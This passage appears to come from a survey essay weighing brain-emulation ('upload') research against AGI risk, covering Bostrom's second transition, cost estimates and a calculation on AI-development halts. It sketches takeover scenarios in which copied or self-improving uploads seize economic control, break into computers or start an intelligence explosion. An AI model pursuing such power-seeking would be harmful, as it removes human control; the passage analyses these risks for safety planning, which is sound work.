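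The essay's author replies that a published map would also make partial emulations easier to build. Somebody could enlarge an emulated mouse cortex many times and train it like any other AI. The author also doubts that funders can tell helpful projects from harmful ones, because people have often said their AI research would improve safety when it mainly improved capabilities. That track record is a reason for funders to be sceptical, but it doesn't show that Byrnes is wrong about what a map would reveal.

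Others have proposed funding better brain scanners but not better models of neurons. This might not be safe either, because developers could train AI to imitate recorded brain activity, much as they train language models to imitate text.

### Uploads that drift from human values

If a project did produce uploads, their number could explode and they could build more capable successors, as Shulman (2012) notes in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* It would therefore be reassuring if the first widely used uploads were mentally stable, loyal and humane.

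The first uploads might not meet that standard. Early scanning methods would destroy the brain, so volunteers would probably be unusually willing to take risks. Errors in the learning rules could also change an upload's personality. According to the 2026 memo, an early upload might be "effectively drunk or insane".

Deliberate changes would be riskier. Salamon compares the brain to badly organised code, which is hard to improve one part at a time. But a project could make many random variations of an upload, keep the ones that scored best on a test, and repeat the process. It could then copy the best version onto every available computer. If the improved uploads worked out how to make further improvements, they could start their own intelligence explosion.

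A test of problem-solving would not detect a loss of compassion, and Salamon warns that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". Most random changes to a brain would do harm, so the process would also create many damaged minds. People willing to do this to copies of themselves might not be trustworthy with the result.

Careful uploads could stop after a few small improvements and use their extra ability to study alignment. They could also pause between improvements to look for safer methods. Both precautions would fail if a competitor kept going. Salamon adds that competition alone could erode human values if employers could separate the skills they wanted from the rest of a person's mind.

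A faithful upload could also be dangerous. Many copies of one person, with shared aims and little need to negotiate, could gain control of the economy or break into other people's computers. A government could upload an official at a moment of great loyalty and reset the upload to that state whenever its opinions changed. Salamon notes that the same technique would let researchers test an upload repeatedly and give it a tightly defined role, though she accepts that moral objections might rule this out.

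A commenter on the essay against emulation research argues that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, and that people would have little power compared with enhanced uploads. High running costs would limit the number of uploads, but would also mean only governments and large companies could afford them. A project could reduce the danger by uploading many people who could restrain one another, but this would work only if no single upload or group of copies got far ahead of the rest.

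### The second transition

Uploads would not remove the need to deal with superintelligent AI. Salamon says that emulation is an unstable stage, since uploads could design AGI faster than biological researchers can. It would end either in AGI or in some lasting way of stopping the research. Bostrom calls the later change from uploads to AI a second transition, and *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of that part of his book, gives several reasons why it might be gentler than going straight to AI:

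- Uploads would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them.
- The difference in ability between the AI and the minds controlling it would be smaller, which probably makes control easier.
- If the uploads were more intelligent than biological humans, they would have a better chance of solving the alignment problem.
- The group that led in uploading could increase its lead and then develop AI without much pressure from rivals.

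Bostrom also considers whether takeoff would be slower if it began with uploads. A slower takeoff would give people more time to respond, but it might also allow several competing groups to become powerful, which he thinks would be worse in other ways. He concludes that uploads would probably make the first transition safer, but that the combined risk of the two transitions is unclear.

Introducing uploads first would be safer overall only if it reduced the risk of the later AI transition enough to outweigh the risk of uploading itself. To use invented numbers, if going straight to superintelligence carried a 30% risk of catastrophe and introducing uploads carried a 10% risk, the later risk would have to fall below about 22%, because 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.7, the chance of avoiding catastrophe without uploads. If introducing uploads carried a 20% risk, the later risk would have to fall below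 12.5%.

Uploads would not reduce the later risk from superintelligence just by working quickly. If they did both alignment and capability research five times faster, alignment would be no further along when AI became dangerous, and that point would come sooner.

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow the longer a situation lasts, from step risks, which come from a single transition and depend mainly on how well people have prepared for it. Nuclear war is a state risk. The arrival of superintelligence might be a step risk, in which case going through the transition twice as fast would not halve the danger. To make the outcome safer, uploads would then need to spend more of their time on preparation than on getting to superintelligence sooner.

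### Whether uploads would come too late

The 2026 memo gives these arguments little practical weight. Uploads would probably arrive at least a year after AGI, and each would cost far more to run than a human expert or an AI system. If the world had the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips at the end of 2027, 1% of them could run about 50 uploads. The chips for a single upload could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

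The author also doesn't expect uploads to be more trustworthy than language models. Researchers can inspect and test language models more easily than they could a copied brain, and even a perfect copy of a good person might behave badly in such strange circumstances. The author sees little need to study uploads as examples of human values either, since language models have learned a great deal about those values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people. But a model can describe human values accurately without acting on them, so this argument is weaker against having uploads do research or make decisions.

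The author thinks uploads could make a difference only if AI development stopped until they were ready. The memo includes a calculation of how much speeding up uploading would help in that case. Suppose a project needs T = 12 months to produce uploads, and the halt collapses at a constant rate h per month. The probability that the halt lasts at least t months is then e^(−ht). Suppose also that an earlier investment of $100 million lets the project finish Δ = 0.3 months sooner.

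The investment helps only if the halt collapses in the last 0.3 months before the original finishing date. If the halt lasts longer, uploads would have arrived in time anyway, and if it collapses earlier, they are still too late. The probability of a collapse in that short period is about

hΔ · e^(−hT)

A very stable halt is unlikely to collapse then, and a very fragile one is unlikely to have lasted that long. The probability is highest when h = 1/T, meaning the halt lasts 12 months on average. At that value of h, the probability is Δ/(eT) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

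The author uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure and multiplies it by three guesses: a 10% chance that uploads would be useful, a 10% chance that world politics would permit a halt, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if uploads arrived in time. On these numbers, $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. If both of the 10% chances were 50%, the benefit would be 25 times larger. The estimate therefore largely reflects the author's doubts that uploads would be useful and that a halt would be politically possible.

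The same formula shows that making a halt last longer would help much more than finishing the project slightly sooner. The table gives results for halts of different average lengths. It includes a three-year project because the 12-month estimate assumes help from superintelligent AI, which a halt would presumably prevent.

| Average length of the halt | Chance it outlasts a 12-month project | Chance it outlasts a 36-month project | Gain from finishing the 12-month project 0.3 months sooner |
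|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | Almost none | 0.2 percentage points |
| 1 year | 37% | 5% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5 years | 82% | 55% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 20 years | 95% | 86% | 0.1 percentage points |

For a 12-month project, extending the average halt from one year to five raises the chance of success by 45 percentage points, nearly 50 times the maximum gain from early investment. With a durable halt, uploads would probably arrive in time even without early investment.

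The formula assumes that nobody knows when the halt will end. If a treaty were due to expire on a fixed date and uploads would otherwise be ready a week later, finishing 0.3 months sooner would mean they were ready before the treaty expired.

A slow takeoff could give uploads time to contribute without a halt in AI development. If superintelligence came ten years after AGI and uploads took three, they would have seven years to contribute, or 35 years of thinking at five times human speed. In a one-year takeoff they would have none. But ordinary AI would also keep improving. If the cost of running AI of a given ability kept falling tenfold a year, it would be a thousand times lower by the time uploads arrived. People would then have little reason to use uploads for most research, but might still want their judgement on questions where they didn't trust AI.

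Cruder uploads might be ready earlier. A commenter on the essay against emulation research suggests emulations that behave like the original person for a limited time and then restart. Many copies could divide a problem and pass on their results. The essay's author doubts that copies lasting 30 minutes could do enough, finds five to ten hours more plausible, and thinks a month would probably be enough. These are guesses, and a copy that could learn for hours would already need much of what scientists find hardest to model.

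### Where the three views part

The essay against emulation research agrees with people who want uploads first that an accurate upload would be valuable, but disagrees about whether a project could produce one before AI developers used its partial results. Both the essay and the memo argue against spending heavily on uploading now, the essay because successful research would make AI much more dangerous, and the memo because the research would have almost no effect on AI.

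They also disagree about how trustworthy uploads would be compared with the alternatives. Bostrom thinks the case for promoting uploading is stronger if people are unlikely to solve the AI control problem by themselves. Someone who expects alignment to fail may prefer even a flawed human mind to an AGI, but someone who expects developers to align AGI reliably has less reason to want uploads, especially if the first ones might be unstable.

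The sources disagree most about what to do if governments ban AGI research. One commenter on the essay thinks funding emulation would then be the safest way forward. The memo treats such a ban as the only situation in which uploads might matter. The essay argues that emulation research would weaken the ban, because it would keep producing ideas that anyone could use to build AGI. It makes an exception if another group has already worked out the brain's algorithms but has not yet built a dangerous AI with them. An emulation project would then reveal little that was new, so it might be worth racing to finish an upload.
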